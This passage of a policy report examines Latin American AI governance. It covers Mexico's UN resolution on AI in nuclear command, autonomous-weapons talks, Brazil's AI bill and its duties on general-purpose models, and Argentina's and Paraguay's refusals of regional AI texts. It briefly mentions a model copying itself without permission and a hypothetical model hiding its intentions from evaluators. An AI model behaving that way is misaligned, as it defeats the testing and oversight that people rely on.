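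Mexico and its allies have continued to press nuclear-armed states over AI. Braulio Fausto, a disarmament adviser at Mexico's UN mission, spoke about AI in nuclear weapons systems at a forum covered in *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons* (Karim, 2026). The forum preceded the first review conference of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans them for the states that join it. On 4 December 2026, the treaty's 75 parties called on nuclear-armed countries to keep their weapons under human control and warned about AI in command systems, according to *UN conference warns nuclear nations against AI use* (Lederer, 2026). All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference.

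The subject was also on the agenda of the First Committee's 2026 session, held from 5 October to 6 November (UNODA, *General Assembly First Committee eighty-first session 2026*, 2026). It is unclear whether the committee adopted a second resolution on it.

### Mexico's reasons and the Treaty of Tlatelolco

Mexico explained its proposal to the First Committee on 8 October 2025. In *Intervención de la Emb. Alicia Buenrostro Massieu*, Buenrostro Massieu (2025) described the possibility that AI might one day make decisions about the use of nuclear weapons as a "once unimaginable reality". She asked the committee to deal urgently with this risk and its "catastrophic consequences". She also objected to algorithms replacing people in other critical decisions about war, and called for a binding instrument on autonomous weapons "without delay or preconditions".

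In the same speech, she noted that the world had spent around $100 billion on nuclear weapons in 2023 and asked what that money could have done for humanitarian aid or the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. The ambassador was linking development and catastrophic risk, two subjects that the region's AI declarations treat separately.

Latin American diplomats have a precedent for this work in the Treaty of Tlatelolco, drafted in Mexico City and opened for signature in 1967. The treaty made Latin America the first populated region to declare itself free of nuclear weapons. Anduiza (2026) looks back to it in *Latin America's Long Game*, an article on nuclear disarmament and AI.

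The immediate background to the treaty was the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when Soviet missiles in Cuba brought the superpowers close to nuclear war. Mexico then led negotiations among countries that had no nuclear weapons. The treaty bars members from testing, making, acquiring or using them, and from allowing anyone else to station them on their territory. A regional agency, OPANAL, oversees compliance, and members also accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency.

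The negotiators also wrote a protocol in which nuclear powers promise to respect the zone and not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against its members. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States have all ratified it. The region's governments started with rules for themselves and then obtained legal promises from much stronger states.

Argentina and Brazil, which had the region's most advanced nuclear programmes, did not fully join the treaty until 1994. Cuba was the last to join, in 2002, and all 33 states in the region are now members. The treaty survived the delay because willing countries could bring it into force among themselves. In 2025, the First Committee adopted its resolution on the treaty without a vote, so even Argentina did not formally oppose it.

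Resolution 80/23 follows only the second half of this method. Latin American states asked the nuclear powers for a commitment but had no nuclear command systems of their own to restrict.

The full method would be harder to apply to frontier models. A government can find out whether a foreign army is storing a warhead on its soil, but a model may run in a data centre abroad while people use it on their phones in Lima. A regional agreement would therefore have to cover market access. For example, governments could agree that public bodies will buy only models that an outside evaluator has tested, and then ask the developers' home countries to support the rule. Like Tlatelolco's early members, the first countries to join would have the problem of accepting restrictions before their largest neighbours did.

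### The campaign for a treaty on autonomous weapons

Costa Rica took the regional lead on autonomous weapons in February 2023, when it hosted a conference in Belén, near San José. Nearly all of the region's governments took part. In the Belén Communiqué, they supported urgent negotiations on a legally binding instrument that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate others. They also insisted on meaningful human control, so that someone remains responsible for any deaths the weapons cause.

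The communiqué is a political declaration, like the ethics declaration that ministers approved in Santiago eight months later. Unlike the ministers in Santiago, who relied on voluntary cooperation, the governments at Belén asked for a treaty with prohibitions.

In October 2023, Guterres and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross called for new international law on autonomous weapons, and Guterres wanted a binding instrument by 2026 (Stop Killer Robots, an international campaign coalition, 2023). The Assembly adopted its first resolution on these weapons later that year. The resolution received 152 votes in favour in the full Assembly, and its 2024 successor received 166 (Podar, *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*, 2024). The 2024 text also provided for talks in New York open to every state (Stop Killer Robots, *161 states vote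 against the machine at the UN General Assembly*, 2024).

In December 2025, the Assembly adopted a third resolution on autonomous weapons by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions. Argentina and Nicaragua abstained, and no country in the region voted against it. Both countries also abstained on the broader resolution on military AI, which passed by 167 to 5. The First Committee voted on autonomous weapons again in autumn 2026, with 163 states in favour (Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*), seven more than at the same stage a year earlier.

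The main talks on autonomous weapons take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. In 2023 its members asked a group of government experts to draft elements of a possible agreement, without deciding whether the result would be binding. The Netherlands chaired the group and revised a single text after each round.

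Brazil became a leading advocate of turning that text into a treaty. In September 2025, it spoke for 42 countries that considered the text good enough to start negotiations, and a year later more than 70 states held that view, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The expert group reached consensus on a text in early September 2026, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

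Two months later, at the convention's review conference, governments had to decide what to do with it. Brazil, Mexico and Panama, together with Austria, Belgium, Ireland and New Zealand, proposed negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control. In a video message, Guterres urged delegates to move towards a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions" (Deen, 2026, *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*).

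The proposal failed. On 21 November, the conference agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 and made no commitment to binding rules (Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026)). Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, told reporters that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy". Campaigners blamed the outcome on Russia and the United States in particular.

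The convention works by consensus, so one government can block a decision that nearly everyone else supports. The Assembly votes by majority and could start its own treaty negotiations, as it did for the nuclear ban treaty in 2017, when the Costa Rican diplomat Elayne Whyte Gómez presided over the conference. That treaty is strict, but none of the nuclear-armed states has joined it. A majority vote on autonomous weapons would probably also lead to stronger rules that the main military powers would not accept. Latin American governments may still prefer that to two more years of talks, particularly if they expect a treaty to make the weapons less acceptable over time.

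### Why diplomats speak of catastrophe and digital ministers rarely do

The people who negotiate these texts mostly come from different parts of government. The table compares their work with the regional declarations on AI.

| | AI in nuclear command | Autonomous weapons | Regional AI declarations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who negotiates for the region | Disarmament diplomats | Disarmament diplomats | Mainly digital and science ministries |
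| How governments decide | Majority vote | Majority vote in New York, consensus in Geneva | Consensus |
| Whose conduct the rules would limit | Nine nuclear-armed states | All armed forces, including the region's own | Mainly the region's own governments |
| Main dangers | Accidental or unauthorised nuclear war | Arms races, escalation and killing without human control | Bias, exclusion, disinformation and dependence |

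Disarmament diplomats already have language for describing catastrophe. In resolution 80/23, the Assembly recalled a document from its 1978 special session on disarmament that linked preventing nuclear war to the survival of humankind. Diplomats already accept that a nuclear war would be catastrophic, so Mexico only had to argue that AI might make one more likely. A digital minister who raised severe risk from frontier models would first have to persuade colleagues that the danger is real.

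Mexico put its resolution to a vote, so it could lose Argentina's support and still win by more than a hundred votes, whereas the regional summits work by consensus.

Latin American governments support the nuclear resolution partly because it would restrict other countries. That does not explain their support for autonomous weapons rules, which would also apply to their own armies, or their silence on frontier models, whose developers are all foreign. If these governments considered only the burden on the region, they should find model-level rules about as easy to support as rules on other countries' nuclear arsenals.

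The more important difference may be what the governments hope to gain. Mexico wants only that nuclear command systems never fail, but digital ministries want investment, cheap access, training and data centres from the companies that build or run AI, and may not want to begin by demanding safety tests. Costa Rica's record fits this explanation. Its diplomats hosted the Belén conference and sponsored Mexico's resolution, while its technology minister spoke mainly about investment at the UN dialogue in Geneva.

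### The limit of these rules

Both efforts propose use-based rules, since they deal with how armed forces use AI. Suppose a defence ministry licenses a general-purpose model to summarise early-warning reports. Under resolution 80/23, the ministry should keep people in control of the system, but the company that built the model would have no duty to test it, disclose its error rate or report an incident. Acheson noted that technology companies were already trying to enter nuclear systems, but the Assembly addressed its demands to states.

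If the same model helped a civilian user design a pathogen, neither the nuclear resolution nor a treaty on autonomous weapons would apply. The 26 votes for the paragraph on catastrophic outcomes therefore don't show support for rules on the models themselves. But they make it harder for those governments to call such warnings exaggerated, since hallucinations, intrusions and misplaced trust can occur in civilian systems too.

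That connection is hard to pursue within the UN because the scientific panel covers only civilian AI, and disarmament diplomats have no mandate over the companies that develop the models. Mexico has people working in both areas. Without any change to the panel's mandate, Mexico could ask it to examine the technical failures listed in Mexico's resolution as they occur in civilian frontier models.

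## Brazil's AI bill and the duties it puts on powerful models

Brazil's senators have gone further than any other legislators in the region towards regulating frontier models directly. In December 2024 they approved PL 2338/2023, a general AI bill that would require developers of some general-purpose models to assess and document risks before release. The bill has been in the lower house, the Chamber of Deputies, since then, so these duties are not yet binding.

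### Where the bill stands in December 2026

Rodrigo Pacheco, then president of the Senate, introduced the bill in 2023, and Senator Eduardo Gomes of the opposition Liberal Party wrote the version that passed. The Senate approved it on 10 December 2024 in a symbolic vote, without recording how each member voted. Three senators declared themselves against it, according to Congresso em Foco.

The Chamber took up the bill five months later. Congresso em Foco reported that its Speaker, Hugo Motta, set up a special committee and chose the deputy Aguinaldo Ribeiro as rapporteur, to write the committee's version. The committee held 12 public hearings between May and September 2025, according to Data Privacy Brasil (2025). In December 2025 the government sent Congress a companion bill on the system of regulators that would enforce the law, as the lawyers' institute IAB describes in *Indicação nº 121/2025*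 (2025). The senators could not safely settle this part themselves, because Brazil's constitution lets only the president propose laws that give federal agencies new tasks.

Deputies then postponed the vote repeatedly. In June 2026 Ribeiro was still writing his report (Correio do Povo, *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana e condiciona a alinhamento*). Motta wanted an understanding with the Senate before going ahead (Lins, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*, 2026). He had a practical reason, since the bill returns to the Senate if deputies change it. By July the vote had been postponed until after the October general elections (Startupi, *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal*, 2026). On 1 October the Chamber was still discussing the bill, along with 37 related proposals (Senado Notícias, *Descartada em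 encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada*, 2026).

There is no sign of a vote since then. After the elections, deputies passed a technology bill in early December, but it dealt with competition in digital markets (Câmara dos Deputados, *Motta comemora aprovação do projeto de lei dos mercados digitais*). The clearest effect of the elections on the AI bill has therefore been to delay it. A newly elected Chamber takes over on 1 February 2027 and will decide on the bill if the current deputies have not voted by then. Under the Chamber's rules, the bill would survive the change because it came from the Senate, but its special committee would dissolve, so someone else may have to write the report on it.

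Ribeiro has only hinted at what he would change. In June 2026, on a panel about technological sovereignty at a conference in Lisbon, he called for a "living law" (PB Agora, *Em Lisboa, Aguinaldo defende ‘Lei Viva’ para IA*, 2026). He presumably meant a law that officials can adapt as the technology changes. Two weeks later he urged Congress to prioritise a separate bill with incentives for data centres, but ruled out adding those incentives to the AI bill (Sobreira, *Relator do PL da IA pede prioridade para projeto que incentiva investimentos*, 2026). Neither remark shows whether he would keep the duties on general-purpose models, so the Senate's version remains the best guide to those duties.

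### Which models would count

Most of the bill regulates AI according to its use. It treats AI as high-risk in areas such as hiring, school admissions, access to essential services, medical diagnosis and border control. People affected by these systems could demand an explanation, contest a decision and ask for a person to review it.

The duties on general-purpose AI are separate and depend mainly on whether a system poses systemic risk. *Complementação de Voto*, the report and draft that Gomes presented days before the final vote, defines systemic risk as potential adverse effects of a general-purpose and generative system "with significant impact on individual and social fundamental rights". It sets no threshold for computing power or capability.

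Brazil's definition depends entirely on a model's effect on rights, whereas the EU's starts from the capabilities of the most advanced models. Brazil's may therefore cover more models and still leave doubt about the most dangerous ones. A cheap chatbot that gives millions of people biased answers about welfare benefits might count. A more capable model with few users that might help someone make a pathogen ought to count too, since life and health are fundamental rights, but an official would have to argue this with little support from the definition.

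A computing threshold is imperfect because it measures the computing used to train a model, and a small model can be more dangerous than a large one. But a developer knows before launch whether it has crossed the threshold. Under the Brazilian definition, it would instead have to predict how its product will affect society, and it has an obvious interest in predicting a small effect. The regulator could correct a wrong classification after hearing the company's defence.

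The bill exempts research, testing and development before a system reaches the market, but it would still cover tests in real conditions. Some of the failures ministers described in Seoul, such as a model copying itself without permission, could happen at this stage. The exemption matters little for now, because developers train frontier models outside Brazil.

### What developers would have to do

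The bill would require every developer of a general-purpose or generative AI system to do a preliminary assessment of its risks, including possible systemic risk. For other AI systems, senators reduced this assessment from an obligation to a good practice, and companies that do it may receive more favourable treatment from regulators.

If the system poses systemic risk, its developer would have further duties before offering it commercially:

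- describe the model, and document the tests and analyses used to identify and manage reasonably foreseeable risks;
- document the risks that remain after development;
- use only training data that it collected and processed lawfully, and publish a summary of that data;
- follow standards for reducing the use of energy and other resources;
- write technical documentation and instructions that other companies can understand.

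These rules apply to the model itself, but only the requirement to document tests and remaining risks deals directly with safety. The developer would choose and run the tests and write up the results, and would not need an outside evaluation or permission to launch.

All developers, distributors and users of AI in business or government would also have a general duty to guarantee the *segurança* of their systems, with the details left to later regulation. The word can mean either safety or security, and which meaning regulators adopt could matter a great deal. They could require tests for dangerous capabilities if they took it to mean safety, but might accept good passwords and encryption if they took it to mean security.

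The national data protection agency, ANPD, would coordinate enforcement. Existing regulators would keep the lead in their own sectors, such as health or finance, and ANPD would cover activities that have no regulator, as Brasil de Fato explained. A frontier model does not belong to any one sector, so ANPD would probably supervise its developer. The agency knows how companies handle personal data, but it would need different specialists to judge whether a model can help someone design a pathogen. Researchers have proposed a Brazilian safety institute that could supply some of that expertise, but the Senate did not create one.

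Penalties start with a warning. Fines can reach 2% of a corporate group's revenue in Brazil, capped at 50 million reais (roughly $10 million) per violation. The authorities could also suspend a system temporarily or permanently, which is a much more serious threat to a large company than a fine.

### Serious incidents and autonomous weapons

A company would have to report serious security incidents to the authorities. These include risks to life, interruptions of critical infrastructure, severe damage to property or the environment, and serious violations of fundamental rights. The regulator would set the deadline and could order the company to limit or reverse the damage.

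This reporting duty covers some catastrophic harms, but mostly after they have begun. Suppose a company discovers during an internal test that its released model can hide its intentions from evaluators. Nobody has been hurt and no service has stopped, so the company could argue that it has nothing to report. Whether regulators would accept that argument depends on rules they have not yet written.

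Senators banned anyone from developing, deploying or using autonomous weapons, but they exempted AI that is developed and used solely for national defence. An army could therefore commission an autonomous drone for its own use without breaking the law. The ban would still cover police forces, security companies and criminals, and arguably an army that adapted a civilian model for use in a weapon.

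Brazil has campaigned abroad for a treaty that would limit what armies can do, so its own bill's exemption for military systems is awkward. The EU's AI Act also leaves out military systems, so the exemption is not unusual. In proposals written for the deputies' advisers, Data Privacy Brasil (2025) asked for limits on it.

A short paragraph after the list of bans may matter more for frontier models. It requires developers to take measures to curb the use of their systems for any of the prohibited purposes, which also include producing child sexual abuse material and inducing people to harm themselves or others. The developer of a general-purpose model would therefore need safeguards against these uses, even if it never sells to anyone who intends them. The duty applies regardless of the model's size or systemic risk. But the list does not include biological weapons or cyberattacks, the two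 dangers that most worried the governments at Bletchley Park.

### How the duties changed in the Senate

The original bill, Senado Federal's *PL 2338/2023* (2023), included a principle of preventing "systemic risks" from intentional and unintentional uses of AI and from its unforeseen effects. By December 2024 senators had shortened this to preventing "risks and harms". They had also added the specific duties for systems with systemic risk and the ban on autonomous weapons, so the later text has stronger rules despite its weaker principles.

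In his report, Gomes rejected four amendments by Senators Mecias de Jesus, Izalci Lucas and Laércio Oliveira that would have confined the duties on general-purpose models to high-risk systems. The amendments would have removed most of the bill's model-level rules. Gomes reasoned that the text already limited the duties to systems with systemic risk. He accepted Senator Alessandro Vieira's proposal to cover generative systems and partly accepted one requiring intelligible documentation.

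The deal of 5 December removed another safeguard, Article 31 of the draft. The article would have required developers to take measures, before selling an AI system, to identify, analyse and mitigate reasonably foreseeable risks to fundamental rights, the environment, freedom of expression, access to information and information integrity. Gomes removed it at the opposition's request, Brasil de Fato reported, although he had just defended information integrity as a concept accepted by the UN and the G20.

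The dispute was about freedom of expression, which opposition leader Marcos Rogério feared the references to information integrity would harm. André Fernandes, who directs a law and technology research institute in Recife, attributed the removal to pressure from supporters of former president Jair Bolsonaro among the rapporteur's allies. He thought the removal might make little difference, since information integrity remained among the bill's founding principles. That may be true for disinformation, but the loss was larger for model safety because the bill no longer contained a clear general duty to mitigate foreseeable risks before release. Nobody in the dispute seems to have objected to that duty as such.

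The government shares responsibility for weakening the bill. In November 2024 an article in Brasil de Fato accused it of helping to dismantle the bill in the Senate, days after Lula told G20 leaders that AI governance should maximise opportunities and mitigate risks. After amendments from several parties, senators also removed internet platforms' algorithms, such as those that recommend posts, from the list of high-risk systems. Gomes agreed that the earlier wording had been too general.

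Companies continued to press their case in the Chamber. In May 2026, an opinion article in Jornal Empresas & Negócios (2026) reported that the business associations ABIACOM and ABES objected to strict joint liability, which could make companies share responsibility for harm even if they had not been negligent. The article warned that a law meant to create legal certainty could instead reduce it.

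Deputies also had close contact with business during their review. A consular cable in the files of Brazil's foreign ministry, Itamaraty (2025), records that Ribeiro and the committee's chair and vice-chair visited San Francisco, and that a company hosted a dinner for them during the visit. This proves that business had access to the deputies, but not that it influenced them. The committee also heard critics of the industry. Nobody can compare what companies requested with what they received until Ribeiro publishes his version of the bill.

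### A new frontier model arrives in Brazil

If the Senate text becomes law, its duties on general-purpose AI would apply 180 days after publication, and most other duties after two years. An American company that then launched a new frontier model in Brazil, through a phone app and an interface that other companies can build on, would be covered even if the app were free, because the bill counts free distribution as putting a system on the market.

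Before launch, the company carries out its preliminary assessment and concludes that the model poses systemic risk. It documents its tests, describes the remaining risks and publishes a summary of the training data. One of those tests shows that, despite the safeguards, the model sometimes gives beginners useful help in attacking an electricity network. The company records this as a remaining risk and launches the model.

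The company has probably not broken the law, since it has met its duty to document the risk. Article 31 might have given ANPD a clear basis for demanding stronger safeguards, because an attack on the grid would affect fundamental rights. Without that article, the agency would have to rely on the general duty of *segurança* and the principle of prevention. The company's lawyers would reply that neither sets a limit on acceptable risk.

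After launch, the company would have to tell users that they are dealing with AI and add an identifier to synthetic images, audio, video and text. It would also have to cooperate with firms that build on the model. If a hospital used the model to help diagnose patients, the rules on high-risk uses could apply to the hospital too. If the hospital changed the system's purpose, it would count as a developer and have a developer's duties.

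Suppose someone uses the model to cut off power in part of Recife. The company must report the incident, and ANPD can order it to limit the damage. The agency could also fine it for earlier violations. If the company's annual revenue in Brazil is 10 billion reais, a 2% fine would be 200 million reais, but the cap reduces this to 50 million, or 0.5% of that revenue, which the company could accept as a business expense.

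Suspension would be harder to ignore, and Brazil has shown that it can cut off a foreign platform. In 2024 the Supreme Court blocked the social network X for more than five weeks, until the company paid its fines and named a legal representative. But blocking a frontier model that hospitals, banks and ministries rely on would also hurt Brazilians. The threat would be more credible if users could switch to another supplier. ECLAC recommends this kind of choice for reasons of sovereignty.

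### Comparison with the EU's rules

The European rules on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine the models' developers in August 2026.

| | EU AI Act | Brazil's Senate text |
|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force | Awaiting a vote in the Chamber |
| Basis for systemic risk | High-impact capabilities, presumed above 10²⁵ operations in training | Significant impact on fundamental rights |
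| Testing | Evaluation, including attempts to make the model misbehave | Documentation of tests that the developer chooses |
| Reducing risk | Explicit duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks | General duty of *segurança*, with no clear standard |
| Protection against theft of the model | Explicit duty | Possibly part of *segurança* |
| Serious incidents | Report without undue delay | Report within a period set by the regulator |
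| Supervisor | The Commission's AI Office | Probably ANPD |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | 2% of revenue in Brazil, up to 50 million reais |

For a company with worldwide revenue of $50 billion, the maximum European fine would be $1.5 billion, about 150 times the Brazilian cap. The EU also has a code of practice that developers can sign to help show that they comply. Signatories must examine four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Brazil has no equivalent code, though ANPD could write one under the Senate text.

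Brazil could narrow the gap with little extra work. Frontier developers that sell in Europe already have to evaluate their models, so deputies could require them to give ANPD the same documents. This would spare Brazil's supervisors from designing tests from scratch, though it would not make them as capable as Europe's. It would also weaken the argument that Brazilian safety rules delay innovation, since developers would already have done most of the required work.

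Latin American legislators mostly copied the part of the EU's AI Act that covers high-risk uses. The EU has now postponed the main duties in that part until 2027 and 2028, but it has kept its rules on powerful models in force.

### The laws and bills of Peru, Chile, Colombia and Mexico

Peru is the only one of these four countries with general AI rules in force. Its law 31814 of 2023 mostly stated principles, but in September 2025 the government issued a regulation with binding rules. The regulation lists prohibited and high-risk uses and takes effect in stages for different sectors. A company that uses AI to select job applicants, for example, has to provide human oversight. The regulation prohibits autonomous lethal systems only in civilian settings, so, like Brazil's bill, it places few limits on the armed forces.

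Chile's government introduced bill 16821-19 in May 2024, and the lower house has since sent it to the Senate. The bill divides AI uses into levels of risk, from unacceptable to minimal. Colombia's government proposed a similar scheme in bill PL 043/2025. Mexico has several competing proposals, including one led by the governing party, Morena, that classifies risks with a traffic-light system. Some Mexican legislators first want to amend the constitution so that the federal Congress can pass a general law on AI.

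| Country | Main text | Use-based duties | Model-level duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | PL 2338/2023, approved by the Senate | Bans, impact assessments and rights for people affected by high-risk uses | Risk assessment, documentation and safeguards against prohibited uses |
| Peru | Law 31814 and its 2025 regulation, in force | Prohibited uses, and transparency and human oversight for high-risk ones | None specific to frontier models |
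| Chile | Bill 16821-19, in Congress | Prohibited uses, and risk management for high-risk ones | None specific to frontier models |
| Colombia | Bill PL 043/2025 | Bans and duties according to risk | None specific to frontier models |
| Mexico | Several proposals, no general law | Controls according to risk in the Morena proposal | None specific to frontier models |

None of these texts appears to contain a computing threshold or a provision on loss of control, as the Seoul statement uses the term. But under Gomes' draft in Brazil, regulators could add new high-risk uses if a system is so opaque that people can hardly control or supervise it, or if it could cause systemic harm, for instance to cybersecurity. Both criteria resemble the concerns about frontier models, but they would classify a use of AI as high-risk rather than set limits on the model itself.

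Brazil's bill would also require the people who supervise a high-risk system to be able to understand it and intervene. But the company could use other effective measures if it proves that human oversight is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. This exception is sensible for a system that makes thousands of harmless decisions a second. For a highly autonomous agent, however, the impossibility of human oversight may be the main danger, and the bill would accept it as a reason to exempt the company.

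The lack of rules for frontier models is more striking in Chile and Mexico than in Peru or Colombia, given what Chilean and Mexican ministers accepted at the Seoul summit. Chile's government sent its bill to Congress that same month, and the bill contained no specific duties for frontier developers.

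## Why Argentina and Paraguay refused texts their neighbours accepted

Most Latin American legislators have left frontier models out of their bills without objecting to rules on them. But Argentina and Paraguay have openly refused AI texts that most of their neighbours accepted. Their records differ a good deal, and the Madrid text is the only one both are known to have refused.

| Text | Argentina | Paraguay | United States |
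|---|---|---|---|
| Cartagena declaration, August 2024 | Signed | Signed | Not involved |
| Montevideo declaration, October 2024 | Not on the OECD's list | Signed | Not involved |
| UN resolution on AI in nuclear command, December 2025 | Against | In favour, in committee | Against |
| UN resolution on autonomous weapons, December 2025 | Abstained | Neither opposed nor abstained | Against |
| Appointment of the UN panel, February 2026 | In favour or did not vote | Against | Against |
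| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | Did not sign | Signed | Signed |
| Madrid Declaration and AI Alliance, November 2026 | Dissociated itself | Dissociated itself | Not involved |
| eLAC2028, December 2026 | Unclear | Unclear | Not involved |

The Argentine and Paraguayan governments have each sided with the United States in a UN vote on AI, though in different votes. It is unclear whether either was among the 24 countries that approved eLAC2028 a month after Madrid.

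### What the two governments refused in Madrid

Digital ministers from the Ibero-American countries met on 3 November 2026, the day before their heads of state and government began a summit in the same city. They approved the Madrid Declaration and launched the AI Alliance by broad consensus, according to La Prensa's *Iberoamérica lanza su primera Alianza de IA* (2026). Argentina and Paraguay dissociated themselves from both, and the other 20 members went ahead.

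The ministers' declaration lists 13 priorities, including equal access to technology. The ministers also promised to prevent fraud, impersonation and malicious uses of AI. They promised to guarantee *seguridad* from the design stage, which was the closest they came to imposing a duty on developers, but they do not seem to have specified who must do this or how.

The leaders adopted their own declaration on 5 November, and Europa Press' *Líderes iberoamericanos rechazan la "coerción" en la región* (2026) lists the objections to it. Argentina dissociated itself from the AI Alliance, a charter on academic mobility and a charter on care. Of these three, Paraguay rejected only the AI Alliance. It did not reject the wording on gender equality, but recorded that it interprets that wording according to its own constitution.

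Both governments, along with Colombia and Costa Rica, also refused a paragraph in which the leaders rejected "coercion and the application of measures contrary to international law" that hold back a state's development. The paragraph names no country, but the United States is the most likely target, since the Ibero-American summits have long condemned its embargo on Cuba.

Andrés Allamand, the head of SEGIB, called the objections "absolutely normal" and said there was consensus on the core of the text. Spain's prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, thought the declaration reflected the region's diversity of opinion.

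Argentina and Paraguay opposed the AI texts on record, although either could easily have let them pass and then never joined the Alliance. The ministers had described cooperation as "gradual, voluntary and flexible", and the Alliance was to open for members only after the leaders had endorsed it. Contributions are voluntary and go up to 500,000 euros a year, according to ABC Color's *Iberoamérica crea una alianza para impulsar una inteligencia artificial propia* (2026).

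Argentina and Paraguay opposed a text about development and inclusion. The Alliance covers shared data, language models and computing power, and no account of it mentions duties on frontier developers. Paraguay's refusal is especially striking because the Alliance is supposed to make AI work better in indigenous languages, and Guaraní is one of Paraguay's two official languages and is spoken by most Paraguayans. If these governments resisted safety rules because they cared more about inclusion, they should have welcomed the Madrid texts.

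At the same summit, Argentina and Paraguay did agree to a new regional body, joining the other 20 countries in creating a network for disaster risk and civil protection. The network will have an early-warning system for several kinds of hazard and a mechanism for responding to emergencies together.

### Objections to regulation, the UN and gender language

Neither government seems to have given a public reason for leaving the AI agreements. Their reasons have to be inferred from what they have said and done elsewhere, and no single reason explains the whole record.

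Opposition to regulation fits Argentina best. President Javier Milei has presented the country as a lightly regulated home for AI since he visited Silicon Valley in 2024. That year, Argentina alone refused the statement on regulating AI by the heads of the G20's parliaments. In Madrid he praised his government's deregulation and tax cuts, according to ANDigital's *Milei reafirmó en Madrid su compromiso con “la libertad individual* (2026). But the Alliance would not regulate anyone, and the nuclear resolution makes demands only of states with nuclear weapons, which Argentina does not have.

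Paraguay has shown little sign of objecting to AI rules as such. Its ministers signed in Montevideo, where the roadmap described regulation as essential to prevent harm. Less than six weeks before Madrid, its Chamber of Deputies hosted a regional meeting at which 35 countries approved guidelines for ethical and inclusive AI, according to La Nación's *Resolución de Asunción* (2026). The deputies do not conduct foreign policy, so this was not a reversal by the government, but the meeting does show that the subject was acceptable in Asunción.

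Argentina has stated its objection to UN authority much more clearly. In September 2024 Milei told the General Assembly that the UN had become a "Leviathan" that wanted to decide how everyone should live, and Argentina dissociated itself from the Pact for the Future, a broad agreement on reforming international cooperation. In doing so, it also refused the Pact's annex, the Global Digital Compact, which contained the commitment to create the scientific panel and the dialogue on AI. But when the United States forced a vote on the panel's members in February 2026, Argentina did not vote against them.

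Paraguay voted against the panel, but the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* includes no Paraguayan explanation. The American delegate told the Assembly to concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid instead of trying to "regulate or stifle" technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition. Paraguay may have shared all the American objections, or only the one about how the UN chose the members. It voted for the nuclear resolution, so general hostility to the UN is an unlikely explanation.

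This objection explains little about Madrid, because the Ibero-American summits are not part of the UN. Milei had a broader complaint there and wanted multilateral programmes to justify their funding and stop duplicating one another's mandates. He does not oppose all international institutions, since in the same speech he referred to Argentina's request that the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea halt an oil project near the Falkland Islands.

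At the previous summit, in Cuenca, Ecuador, in 2024, 18 of the 19 delegations backed a text on gender equality, climate change, the UN's 2030 Agenda and the American embargo on Cuba. Only Argentina refused, according to OnCuba News' *Argentina coloca la nota discordante en el coro iberoamericano de naciones*, and the meeting ended without an official declaration. Primicias' *"Hubo posiciones diferentes entre países", dice Canciller de Ecuador* (2024) reported several arguments between Argentina and Cuba, so gender was probably not the only obstacle.

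In Madrid, Paraguay handled gender and AI separately. It could accept disputed wording by recording its own interpretation, so it had no need to leave the AI agreement over such wording. Argentina's objection to the care charter may well have been partly about gender, but the three parts of the AI Alliance contain nothing obvious to object to on those grounds.

Argentina may also have refused because of Milei's feud with the host, Sánchez, whose government was promoting the project. Público's *Milei equipara socialismo y fascismo en la Cumbre Iberoamericana ante Sánchez* (2026) reports that Milei skipped the opening ceremony and the king and queen's dinner but met Santiago Abascal, leader of the far-right party Vox, and equated socialism with fascism in front of Sánchez, a socialist. But Argentina had also refused the text in Cuenca, where Ecuador was the host, and the feud does not explain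 why Paraguay left the Alliance.

### American offers and pressure

Paraguay's clearest tie to the United States on AI is its membership of Pax Silica, which it joined in October 2026, less than two weeks before the Madrid meeting. Gómez Villegas (2026), in *Paraguay se suma a iniciativa de EE.UU*, calls Pax Silica the State Department's main AI initiative. According to La Nación's *Peña consolida alianza estratégica en tecnología e IA con los EE. UU* (2026), foreign minister Rubén Ramírez Lezcano signed at the State Department with Jacob Helberg, the American under secretary for economic affairs, and Paraguay became the 26th member.

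President Santiago Peña justified the decision on development grounds. He wants Paraguay to produce technology as well as consume it, and to use its clean energy to attract investment and jobs, as La Nación reported in *Paraguay busca ganar protagonismo tecnológico tras su ingreso a Pax Silica* (2026). Ministers at the regional summits say much the same about their own countries. Peña differs mainly in expecting the investment to come through a partnership with Washington. The coalition aims to counter China in AI supply chains, according to Última Hora's *Paraguay se une a Pax Silica* (2026). Joining probably hurt Paraguay less than it would have hurt its neighbours, because Paraguay recognises Taiwan and has no diplomatic relations with Beijing.

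No public evidence shows that Pax Silica influenced Paraguay's refusal in Madrid, though the timing suggests it. El Salvador joined Pax Silica months before Paraguay, yet it neither dissociated itself in Madrid nor gave up its role in the UN dialogue. That is a good reason to doubt the influence, since membership evidently does not oblige a government to refuse other AI agreements. Paraguay voted against the UN panel eight months before it joined Pax Silica, and no public evidence connects the two.

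Argentina's ties are larger and mostly financial. In October 2025 the US Treasury agreed a $20 billion currency swap with Argentina's central bank to support the peso. President Trump publicly linked American generosity to the result of Argentina's midterm elections that month. Argentina voted against the nuclear resolution in committee on 31 October, five days after the elections. Argentina therefore had good reason to avoid annoying Washington, although the condition Trump stated publicly did not concern UN votes.

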